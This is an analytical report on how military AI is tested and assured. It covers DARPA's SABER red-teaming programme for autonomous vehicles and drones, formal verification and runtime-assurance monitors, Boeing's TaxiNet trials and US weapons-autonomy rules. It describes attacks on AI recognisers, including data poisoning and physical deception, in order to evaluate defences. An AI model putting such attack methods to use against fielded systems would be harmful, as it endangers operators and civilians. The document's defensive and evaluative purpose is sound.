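| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous vehicle crossing rough terrain | Drone with rotors |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, laser ranging, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal imaging |
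| Red team's aim | Lower the vehicle's average speed | Make more reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
| Planned location | West Coast | East Coast |

Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each. The government team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which gives a baseline, and then adds the contractors' techniques.

### What a better attack score means

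DARPA measures the red team with a formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect the importance of each factor in that exercise. A high score means the attack is damaging, fast and cheap. DARPA wants the score to rise above its baseline by 10% in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

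Suppose that a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 15 km/h under attack, so P is 0.75. Let T and C both be 0.6, and let performance have half the weight and the other two a quarter each. The sum in brackets is 0.675 and the score is 1.48. A 40% rise takes the score to 2.07, and the red team could achieve it in two very different ways:

| | Vehicle's speed under attack | T and C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
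| Baseline | 15 km/h | 0.60 each | 1.48 |
| More damaging attack | 7.3 km/h | 0.60 each | 2.07 |
| Quicker, cheaper attack | 15 km/h | 0.21 each | 2.07 |

It makes sense to score attacks higher when they take few resources, because an enemy is more likely to use them. But a commander couldn't tell from the score alone whether the vehicle will lose a quarter of its speed or nearly two-thirds. Bastian's slides also describe the inverse of the score as a stand-in for security risk. The inverse falls when the attacks get better, so it behaves more like a measure of how secure the system is, and anyone who reads it as risk would wrongly conclude that better attacks make the system safer.

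The 40% target measures the attackers' progress, so it is a poor guide to whether the vehicle is good enough to field. A weak baseline would make the target easy to reach. To judge the vehicle, testers need the separate figures for speed, time, cost and access.

### Where SABER stood in late 2026

DARPA expected to start SABER in early November 2025, but the known contracts came later. HigherGov, a contracts database, lists one worth up to $4.7 million that runs from February 2026 to January 2028 and attracted 51 bids. BidPulsar, another database, names Lockheed Martin as the winner. BAE Systems won $3.9 million in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to lead work on physical attacks. The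 three contracts total about $12.6 million.

If DARPA's 24-month schedule began in February 2026, the ground exercise started in June and three of its four experiments should have taken place by the end of November. The air exercise would run from March to November 2027. No results are public, but the work may still be on schedule, since much of it is secret and the contractors need DARPA's permission to publish.

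It is also uncertain who will use the red team's methods afterwards. In March 2025 DARPA listed the Pentagon's operational test office first among the intended recipients, along with Cyber Command and an army office that simulates threats. About two months later, the defence secretary's order cut the test office by at least half. Even if the methods are good, the test office may have too few people to use them.

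### What is visible on the Chinese side

Chinese defence researchers worry about the same attacks, but there is less public evidence of how anyone tests PLA systems against them.

The most specific guidance is CICC's voluntary reliability standard. As written, its test techniques partly overlap with SABER's. It also requires a preset response to uncertain outputs, a kind of defensive measure that SABER leaves to others. But because developers set many of the limits themselves, they have little reason to design an attack that defeats their own product.

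PLA buyers also show some awareness of this threat, but the benchmark datasets in their request for deepfake detectors are a fixed test. A forger who can try new fakes against a detector will look for kinds that the datasets lack, so a high score on the datasets is weak evidence that the detector would keep working against an opponent.

Chinese universities with defence ties, such as Beihang, also publish attacks on AI systems and defences against them. As with American studies, interpreting their accuracy figures requires knowing whether the attacker adapted to the defence and whether the attack would work outdoors. Good published research shows that China has people with the skills for a red team, but not how robust a PLA drone is.

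It is unknown whether the PLA has an operational red team for AI. The PLA has long used units that play the enemy in exercises, so the idea would be familiar. But an opposing unit that jams a drone's radio tests something different from a team that corrupts the drone's training data or alters the input to its recogniser.

The lack of a visible Chinese equivalent to SABER is weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders know about SABER because DARPA needed contractors and advertised for them. If a PLA research institute set up a similar team with its own staff, it would have no reason to announce the team, and the results would presumably be at least as secret as SABER's.

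### Who benefits from a robust model

Most of the public work on both sides aims to protect the mission. SABER measures speed and completed missions, and CICC's standard focuses on maintaining performance. Both also protect data and models, since poisoning and theft can make a mission fail. The operator benefits too. Bastian said of SABER in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), "Our warfighters deserve to know the AI they're using is secure and resilient".

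Civilians and other third parties get less attention, at least in what SABER counts. An attack that makes a strike drone turn back counts the same as one that makes it hit a civilian lorry instead of a launcher, because the mission fails either way. The ground exercise has a similar gap. Bastian's slides list vehicle safety among the things an attack could affect, but the main measure is average speed, which might not drop at all if an attack stopped the vehicle from noticing a person in its path.

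Turek's example of a successful deception was a tank that a recogniser mistakes for a school bus. This is a failure of combat reliability for the army using the recogniser, because the tank escapes. The opposite mistake, marking a school bus as a tank, is a failure of safety. An enemy could want to cause that mistake too, for example to waste the army's missiles or to provoke an atrocity and publicise it. A defence that keeps the recogniser accurate would help in both cases, so even work aimed purely at winning gives civilians some protection.

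Tuning a defence can reduce one of the two mistakes while increasing the other. Engineers could lower the recogniser's threshold so that it still marks a disguised tank. In the earlier example of launchers and lorries, the recogniser found 15 more launchers at the lower threshold but also wrongly marked 16 more lorries. A red team told only to hide tanks would report that the new setting is more robust. To discover the extra false marks, it would also have to try making lorries look like launchers, and the testers would have to report those errors separately.

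## Can anyone guarantee how a learning system will behave?

Even a skilled red team can try only some of the situations a weapon might meet. Some engineers therefore try to prove how a system will behave across a range of situations, partly because testing costs so much. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for potential bidders on a DARPA programme, cited a RAND estimate that testing self-driving cars on the road could take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

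Any guarantee of how a learning system will behave depends on certain assumptions being true. Engineers have three main ways to make such a guarantee: formal verification, runtime assurance and the assurance case.

### Proving a property of a network

Once training ends, a network is a fixed mathematical function. An engineer can state a property of that function as a theorem, such as "the output stays below some limit for every input in a given set." In formal verification, software tries to prove the theorem or find an input that disproves it.

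Take a network far smaller than any real one, which scores how urgently a drone should avoid another aircraft. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, and it has two neurons, a and b:

a = max(0, 2x − 1)

b = max(0, 1 − 2x)

urgency = a + b

The engineer wants to prove that urgency never exceeds 1.5. A quick method works out the range of each neuron separately. Each can reach 1, so this method only shows that urgency is at most 2, which is too high to prove the limit. But neuron a is above zero only when x is above 0.5, and neuron b only when x is below 0.5. If the software checks those two cases separately, it finds that urgency is at most 1 in both, which proves the property for infinitely many values of x. If the engineer had set the limit at 0.8, the software would have found a counterexample, such as x = 1.

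Splitting can take a lot of computation because each neuron that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons, there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out huge groups of cases at once, but they can still fail on large networks.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers have verified about 50 safety properties of its networks, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* by Genin, Papusha and colleagues. One is that the system gives no alert when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Such a property covers a single decision, but a collision usually results from a series of decisions, and proofs about the whole series are harder.

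ACAS Xu is also easier to verify than the drone's target recogniser because its inputs are a few meaningful numbers, such as distance and speed. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a camera network that takes pictures of 360 by 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. Nobody can specify what a rocket launcher looks like in terms of pixel values. Engineers can prove that small changes to one particular picture do not alter the network's answer, but that proof does not cover a launcher photographed from a new angle.

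### A monitor that can take over

In runtime assurance, a monitor passes on a neural network's commands until a simpler backup has to take over. The network's own behavior remains unproved.

The US Air Force already uses this method with human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. The automatic system, Auto GCAS, then levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same kind of monitor works when the pilot is a neural network, because it checks only where the aircraft is going.

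A simpler example is a vehicle that a network is driving towards a wall, at a top speed of 20 m/s. The monitor must apply the brakes while there is still room to stop:

distance needed = v² / 2a + vt

Here v is the speed, a is the deceleration from braking, and t is the delay before the brakes act. At 20 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², the vehicle needs 40 m to stop. A half-second delay adds 10 m, so the monitor must take over 50 m from the wall. An engineer can prove that the vehicle will then never hit it, whatever the network does.

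The monitor takes over when its readings show just enough room to stop. The proof assumes that the sensors, the brakes and the delay are as the engineer described them. In every row below except the first, one of those assumptions fails.

| What is wrong | True distance at takeover | Distance needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m | 50 m | Stops at the wall |
| Distance reading is 8 m too long | 42 m | 50 m | Hits at 8.9 m/s |
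| Speed reading is 15 m/s instead of 20 | 30 m | 50 m | Hits at 14.1 m/s |
| Wet road cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 50 m | 77 m | Hits at 12.6 m/s |
| Distance reading is stuck at 80 m | Never takes over | 50 m | Hits at 20 m/s |

The mathematics is correct in every row. A second monitor could detect the stuck reading, because the distance should change as the vehicle moves. The steady 8 m error is harder to notice unless another sensor gives a different reading.

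Engineers can also allow for errors in advance. To cover both the wet road and the 8 m error, the monitor would have to take over at about 85 m. On a dry road with a good sensor, the vehicle would then brake 35 m earlier than necessary. A crew that needs to move quickly may switch off a monitor that keeps braking early.

Runtime assurance also helps with retraining. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the safety mechanism again when they change the main controller. They add that runtime assurance should not replace all confidence in that controller, and they ask "who checks the checker?" The usual answer is to keep the monitor and the backup simple enough to verify. That is realistic for a brake, but a monitor that had to tell launchers from lorries would need its own recogniser, which would be harder to verify.

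### Linking evidence to a claim

An assurance case brings proofs and tests together. For the vehicle, the main claim might be that it will not hit a wall at up to 20 m/s. The braking proof supports that claim, provided that four other claims are true:

- The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s².
- The delay never exceeds half a second.
- The speed and distance readings are accurate enough.
- The sensor detects every wall.

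Engineers would support these four claims with track tests, timing measurements and calibration records. If they are 95% confident in each claim, their confidence that all four hold could be as low as 80%, however good the proof is. It would be 81% if the claims were independent.

The case proves only that the main claim follows from the other claims. It is useful because it shows reviewers which assumption has the weakest evidence. Here that is probably the last one, since nobody can test every wall.

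Software can also re-evaluate an assurance case while the vehicle is moving. If the vehicle detects a wet road and assumes braking of 3 m/s², the claim that it can stop within 50 m no longer holds at 20 m/s. The vehicle could restore the guarantee by slowing to just under 16 m/s.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA tried to combine all three routes in its Assured Autonomy programme, which Neema, its manager, planned to run from May 2018 to April 2022. The goal, according to DARPA's web page *Assured Autonomy*, is "continual assurance" for machines with learned components. Developers give a provisional assurance at design time, then monitor and update it as the machine and its surroundings change.

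Researchers were to build design-time tools to verify learned components and search for failures in simulation. They were also to build monitors that would enforce safety limits during operation and detect when the data a system encountered differed from its training data. Other teams supplied vehicles for trials or worked on assurance cases that software could update.

Neema's briefing included these targets as an illustration:

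| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in the system | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitoring | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in the assurance case | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials, compared with the usual 10,000 to 100,000 | One-tenth | One-hundredth | One-thousandth |

The last target would leave only 10 to 100 physical trials. Even if every trial succeeded, 10 independent trials could only rule out failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence, and 100 could only rule out rates above 3%. Proofs and simulations would therefore have to supply nearly all the confidence, so any mistake in their assumptions would matter more than it does now.

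### An aircraft that learned to taxi

Boeing gave the programme an experimental system called TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft on the ground. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline and its angle to it. An ordinary controller then steers using those estimates. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the centreline.

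Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the system in a flight simulator. Boeing did not at first disclose which pictures it had used for training, so the testers did not know where the gaps in the training data were. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position over more than 4,000 runs of 30 seconds. The aircraft could start up to 8 m from the centerline, so they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and required it to stay within that distance afterward.

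The system managed this in only 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. It did badly in the early morning, where another runway crossed its path, and on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. The afternoon problem disappeared when the testers switched off shadows in the simulator. When they gave the controller the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed every case that had failed, so the network's estimates had caused the failures.

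They then retrained the network on new sets of simulated pictures, each the same size as the original set:

| Training pictures | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random mix of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| More evenly spread mix | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra pictures of the runway's start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version did better at the crossing but worse than the two before it on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team further trained the network from the random mix with added pictures of the crossing, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues conclude that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. Their systematic search for failures proves nothing about the conditions they left out.

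A team at Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-systems company, dealt with the remaining failures through runtime assurance. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's position separately, from GPS, conventional image processing and motion sensors. Software selects the most reliable estimate and predicts where the aircraft would stop. If that point is too far from the line, the software slows or halts the aircraft. The engineers generated the selecting and switching software from formal specifications, with a proof that it was correct.

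The team tested the design with deliberately badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning pictures, had to taxi the aircraft at four in the afternoon. The monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides give no failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how often.

Boeing also tried the tools on a small real aircraft. The aircraft steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured the camera, according to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020). Other teams tested an army vehicle and an undersea vehicle. DARPA gave no figures to compare with its targets, and Neema said that important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

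Runtime assurance has since moved closer to military use. Shield AI (2025), a defence company, says it first flew a collision-avoidance system of this kind in June 2025, on a small Cessna, and wants to use the design on aircraft as large as uncrewed fighters. Certifying the learned part is taking longer. In 2025, Boeing tested an automated taxiing system as part of a project with the European aviation regulator to work out rules for such AI, according to Warwick in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*.

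### What DARPA tried next

Assured Autonomy mostly put safeguards around learned components. Its successor, ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning), aims to change how developers build them by combining machine learning with symbolic reasoning, which follows explicit rules. In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) argued that machine learning lacks transparency and robustness, while symbolic systems can be assured but cope badly with real-world uncertainty.

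In the drone, for example, a learned component could pick out wheels and launch tubes, and a written rule could define which combinations count as a launcher. Engineers could check the rule line by line. But if the learned component misclassified a load of drainpipes as launch tubes, a correct rule would still give the wrong answer.

DARPA chose ANSR's research teams in 2023. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, described trust as confidence in a system's ability to perform "an underspecified task". This is a harder goal than formal verification, which needs an exact specification. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) listed ANSR among the programmes in DARPA's budget in July 2025. It is unclear how far the programme had progressed by late 2026.

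AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified), which DARPA announced in 2024, aims to provide mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, including generative AI. Statistics already offers a limited guarantee. If a tester draws 4,612 independent questions at random from a source, a model's measured accuracy will, with 95% confidence, be within two percentage points of its true accuracy on that source. But soldiers will ask different questions, which this guarantee doesn't cover. AIQ is meant to explain when and why a capability appears, which might allow predictions beyond the test. In its call for bids, DARPA said that methods for such guarantees "do not currently exist".

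In December 2025, Kitware, which also works on SABER, announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that it had a $3.7 million contract to build AIQ's evaluation framework and lead its testing. So at the start of 2026, most of AIQ's theoretical claims probably still had to be checked.

In March 2026 DARPA was seeking proposals for CLARA, another programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, according to Granted's *DARPA Launches CLARA Program for High-Assurance AI Systems* (2026). CLARA is fundamental research, which suggests that DARPA does not think ANSR has solved the problem.

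### Chinese research on verification

Chinese engineers use the term high-confidence software (高可信软件) for software they can show behaves as specified. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) has long worked on such software and has extended this work to neural networks. Four of its researchers, Yin, Chen, Liu and Wang, published a method for "complete verification" in an international engineering journal. A verification method is complete if, given enough time, it always produces a proof or a counterexample. The quick range calculation for the two-neuron network was incomplete, because it allowed an urgency of 2 when the true maximum was 1.

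The NUDT method splits the problem into cases and refines it layer by layer. In general, once the software has fixed which neurons in one layer are on, the next layer receives a narrower range of inputs. That may settle some of the next layer's neurons without further splitting, and each one it settles halves the remaining cases. In a network with 300 undecided neurons, settling 100 of them would cut the number of cases by a factor of about 10³⁰.

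*DeepCDCL* (2024), which cites the NUDT paper, saves work with another method, conflict-driven clause learning. When the software reaches a contradiction, it records the cause as a rule. In the two-neuron example, no value of x turns on both a and b, so once the software finds this, it never tries that combination again. In a larger network containing these two neurons, that rule would remove a quarter of all the cases.

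Faster methods let engineers verify larger networks, but they do not make it easier to define a rocket launcher in pixels. The NUDT work shows that the PLA has people with the right skills at its own university. It is much weaker evidence of what the PLA does in practice, since it is unclear whether anyone applies these tools to PLA weapons or whether a proof would count in test and appraisal.

CICC's voluntary reliability standard includes something closer to runtime assurance, a preset response for when a model's output is uncertain. This can miss errors, because a model can be confident and wrong at the same time. The Collins design avoids relying on the network's own confidence by estimating the aircraft's position separately.

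### Do the provable properties matter in battle?

Critics can object that engineers prove the properties that are easy to write down rather than the ones soldiers need. A proof that an aircraft stays near a painted line does not show that a drone will find launchers and spare lorries, which is what an artillery unit wants. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues quote another researcher's view that specification is "arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

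War also undermines the assumptions behind a proof. The Collins design relies first on GPS, which an enemy can jam. Smoke could then block the camera's view, leaving only the motion sensors, whose errors build up. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant 0.01 m/s², the position estimate drifts by 1.5 m, the most Boeing allows, in about 17 seconds. Halting, the safe response on an airfield, may also become dangerous, because a vehicle that halts in the open under fire is an easy target.

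One reply is that simple properties can matter a great deal. Auto GCAS only stops a jet from flying into the ground, but it saved a pilot and a jet. Engineers could specify exactly that an armed drone must stay inside a set area and never release a weapon without a command from the crew. These limits would protect civilians outside the area even if the recogniser were useless, provided the enemy could not falsify the drone's position. Holding fire is also a safe fallback more often than halting is.

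Engineers can also search for the properties that matter, not just the easy ones. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues studied a learned autopilot that flies in formation with a crewed aircraft. They looked for unsafe commands throughout the system, including those from the ground station and the human flight leader, and derived safety requirements from them. This makes engineers less likely to overlook a danger, though it can't show that they have found every danger.

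A third answer is to prove properties of part of the system and measure the rest. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies this approach to TaxiNet. The researchers model the controller and the aircraft's movement, then work out what conditions the vision network's estimates must meet to keep the aircraft safe, without verifying the network directly. Testers can check those conditions on a test range, and a monitor may be able to check them in use.

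These replies make a good case for putting proven limits around a learned weapon, but they don't answer the strongest form of the objection. A drone that stays inside its area and waits for the crew's command can still mark a lorry as a launcher, and the crew can still approve the strike. Evidence about that error still has to come from testing the recogniser and the crew together.

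## What do American ethics and autonomous-weapons rules add to testing?

Tests and proofs cannot settle how much harm to civilians is acceptable. Two sets of Pentagon rules bear on that judgement: five ethical principles for AI from 2020, and a directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023. They require testers to examine things that a test of combat performance could miss, such as whether the crew can stop the drone, but they do not limit how many lorries the drone may wrongly mark as launchers.

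### How much of the five principles can a tester check?

The defence secretary adopted the principles in a memorandum in February 2020. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, repeats them in full and applies them to weapons.

| Principle | What it asks for | What testers could check on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Whether a named person approves each strike |
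| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Whether errors fall mostly on one kind of vehicle or place |
| Traceable | Staff understand how the AI works, and can audit its data and design | Whether the records exist, and whether the crew can predict when the recogniser will fail |
| Reliable | The AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it within them throughout its life | Error rates in the stated uses |
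| Governable | The AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | How quickly the drone obeys an order to stop, with and without jamming |

"Reliable" is the easiest principle to test because it mostly describes what testers already do. "Governable" is partly easy to test. Engineers can send the stop command hundreds of times and measure how quickly the drone responds, but they need a list of unintended consequences before they can test whether the drone avoids them.

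Applying the "equitable" principle to a weapon can expose a danger that an average error rate hides. In the earlier example, the recogniser at its low threshold wrongly marked 18 of 900 lorries, or 2%. Suppose 100 of the 900 lorries were carrying irrigation pipes, which look like launch tubes, and 12 of the 18 errors were among them. The error rate is then 12% for the pipe lorries and 0.75% for the rest, so the drone is 16 times as likely to wrongly mark a lorry carrying pipes as any other lorry. A tester can measure this gap, but the principle sets no limit on how large it may be.

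The "responsible" principle is the hardest to test because it describes people. A log of an officer's approval of a strike doesn't show whether the officer thought about the decision.

The department has tried twice to make the principles more practical. In May 2021 the deputy secretary issued a memorandum with six tenets: governance, troops' trust, the life cycle of AI products and their purchase, requirements validation, cooperation with allies and industry, and the AI workforce. Two directly concern testing. Under the tenet on trust, the department should have a test framework with "real-time monitoring", and under the one on requirements, programmes should write responsible AI into what they order from suppliers. The other four mostly concern how the department organises people and purchases.

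In 2022 the department published an implementation pathway, which divided the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned them to offices, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published on 14 October 2026. The principles were still not ready for testers to use, since the 2023 directive told the AI office and the under secretary for research and engineering to "formulate concrete, testable requirements" for them. The AI office released a voluntary toolkit later that year to help teams identify risks, but each programme still has to choose its own limits.

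### What does Directive 3000.09 require?

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The Department of Defense requires both kinds to be designed so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This does not mean that a person must approve each strike. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the original 2012 directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 version does neither. A commander could exercise judgement before launch by choosing the area, time and type of target.

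Testers can measure whether human judgement is "appropriate" only after someone has defined the term. At the low threshold, the crew has 113 marks to consider, 18 of them lorries. Ten minutes would give them about five seconds per mark. Suppose a trial shows that crews with half a minute per mark reject 15 of the 18 lorries and strike 3, while crews with five seconds reject only 4 and strike 14. People would make every decision in both cases, but the directive gives no rule for deciding whether five seconds is enough.

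Its test rules are more definite. They apply to any weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whatever its purchasing route and whether or not it is on the test office's oversight list:

- Developmental and operational tests must be realistic, take account of an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
- Tests must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the system using new data.
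- After the first operational tests, any further change needs enough testing to show that it has not weakened critical safety features.
- The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. This is one of the few requirements in the directive that engineers could state exactly enough to prove.

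These rules partly fill a gap in the Pentagon's test manual, which excludes software that learns by trial and error. The directive has no such exclusion, so an armed drone that learned to fly this way still needs rigorous testing, but the directive gives no method for doing it. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* correctly reports that the directive has no specific protocols for testing AI, but wrongly reports that it does not cover AI, which its test rules mention several times.

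The directive also takes more account of civilians than the manual does. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which include civilian harm beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. But the mission limits how much safety a programme must provide. The glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the department explains that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. Again, there is no number for the acceptable level.

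### Which weapons need senior approval?

Some autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

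At the first review, officials verify that the design allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to non-targets and comes with adequate test plans. At the second, they verify that tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that trained operators can understand it and switch it off, and that someone will monitor it in use. Both reviews cover the law and the ethical principles. Risk to non-targets is a separate item only at the first review, before there are results from the finished weapon. At the second, officials consider civilians as part of the legal review and under the rule that testing must match the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

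Many weapons never reach these officials. Small changes to the drone would put it in quite different categories:

| Version of the drone | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew selects each launcher and the drone attacks it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The crew sends the drone to attack any launcher it finds in a district | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drone shoots down drones attacking a staffed base, and an operator can stop it | Autonomous, for local defence | No |
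| The drone jams enemy equipment on its own, without physical force | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| The drone is unarmed and sends the positions of launchers to an artillery unit | Probably outside the directive | No |

The second version needs a review because naming a type of target does not count as selecting a target. An operator who names "launchers" still leaves the drone to choose which objects to attack. Autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles are also exempt from review, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack only equipment.

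The last row shows what is probably the most serious gap. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, but an unarmed drone with the same recogniser could make the same mistake, and the artillery could then hit the same lorry. The exclusion probably also covers software that ranks targets for commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would close this gap.

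A weapon that has already passed its reviews needs new ones after retraining only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Retraining the recogniser for snow changes at least two of these. Officials must decide whether the difference is substantial, and the directive gives them no way to measure it.

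The deputy secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". That waiver does not cover the test rules, although the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive those for small weapons.

### Can anyone measure ethical difficulty?

DARPA's ASIMOV programme (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), which began in 2024, aims to quantify part of this problem. Its researchers, who are not building weapons, are developing benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. They use the 2022 pathway as one of their guides.

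Such a benchmark could improve on a single error rate. A launcher beside a clinic on a road full of lorries is a harder case for the drone than a launcher alone in a field, even if the recogniser performs equally well on both. Testers could simulate many versions of each scene, adding people, smoke or pipe lorries one at a time, to find the point at which the drone or its crew starts making unacceptable decisions.

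Any scale of difficulty involves moral choices. One designer might treat a strike near ten bystanders as ten times as difficult as a strike near one. Another might give the top score to any scene with a child in it. Both scales would give consistent results, but the same drone could look ready on one and unready on the other. ASIMOV could make these choices visible and let testers compare systems on the same scenes, but commanders and politicians would still have to choose the acceptable score. It is unclear whether any approval decision has used ASIMOV's measures.

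### How did the 2026 strategy change "Responsible AI"?

For several years the department used "Responsible AI" for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Department of War's AI strategy of January 2026 gave the phrase a different emphasis, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth orders the department not to use models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

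The older principles limit what the department may do with AI, while the new paragraph mainly limits how suppliers may train their models and which uses they may forbid. Hegseth gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for a model's objectivity, which make sense for a chatbot but have little to do with a target recogniser. He also gave them 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, a demand that led to the department's dispute with Anthropic.

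The new wording could also affect the "equitable" principle. Checking whether the recogniser makes more mistakes about farmers' lorries is ordinary error testing, unrelated to ideology, but a cautious official might still avoid anything with "bias" in its title.

The strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", but Hegseth does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. If he means the same, he is telling officials to tolerate some unintended behaviour so that they can move faster.

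He may be right about some systems, depending on how quickly someone notices an error. Suppose the drone would save two soldiers a month and a proper test would delay it by three months. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance the recogniser has a fault that would kill five civilians a month, and that the test would find it. Fielding the drone immediately would save six soldiers. If its users notice the fault within a month, the expected number of civilian deaths is one (0.2 × 5 × 1), so fielding it immediately saves more lives. If nobody notices for a year, the expected number is 12, and testing first saves more. The strategy ranks the two risks in advance for every system, which makes monitoring after fielding more important than before.

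| Earlier rule | What the strategy does to it |
|---|---|
| Ethical principles of 2020 | Does not mention or repeal them |
| Tenets of 2021 and pathway of 2022 | Names neither, but orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line |
| Directive 3000.09 | Does not mention or repeal it |
| Suppliers' limits on lawful military use | Orders the department to use models without them |

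Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticises the strategy for leaving out ethics, but notes that Hegseth had not explicitly rescinded the earlier preference for human control. It raises the concern that commanders would interpret the rules differently or ignore them. The article calls the earlier standard "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners and diplomats but not by the directive. It also suggests that "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only standard, but that phrase governs contracts with suppliers. A company that agrees to it gives up its say over how the department uses the model, and the department must still follow its own directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints,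 which fits the instruction to revise existing guidance.

That instruction could indirectly change the rules for weapons. The directive requires weapons to comply with the 2022 pathway, so if the AI office rewrote the pathway, the requirements would change without an amendment to the directive. A rewrite would be less likely to affect the five principles, because the directive sets them out in full.

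### Is the 2023 directive still in force?

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 also ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In late July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions and leaving the rest of the approach alone. The update was due on 3 September, but no revised text was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 version was probably still in force.

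It is hard to predict whether a new version would be weaker. The memorandum calls for faster deployment and controllable systems, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) also promises clear lines of accountability. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, or give officials a regular chance to remove any that have slowed a programme.

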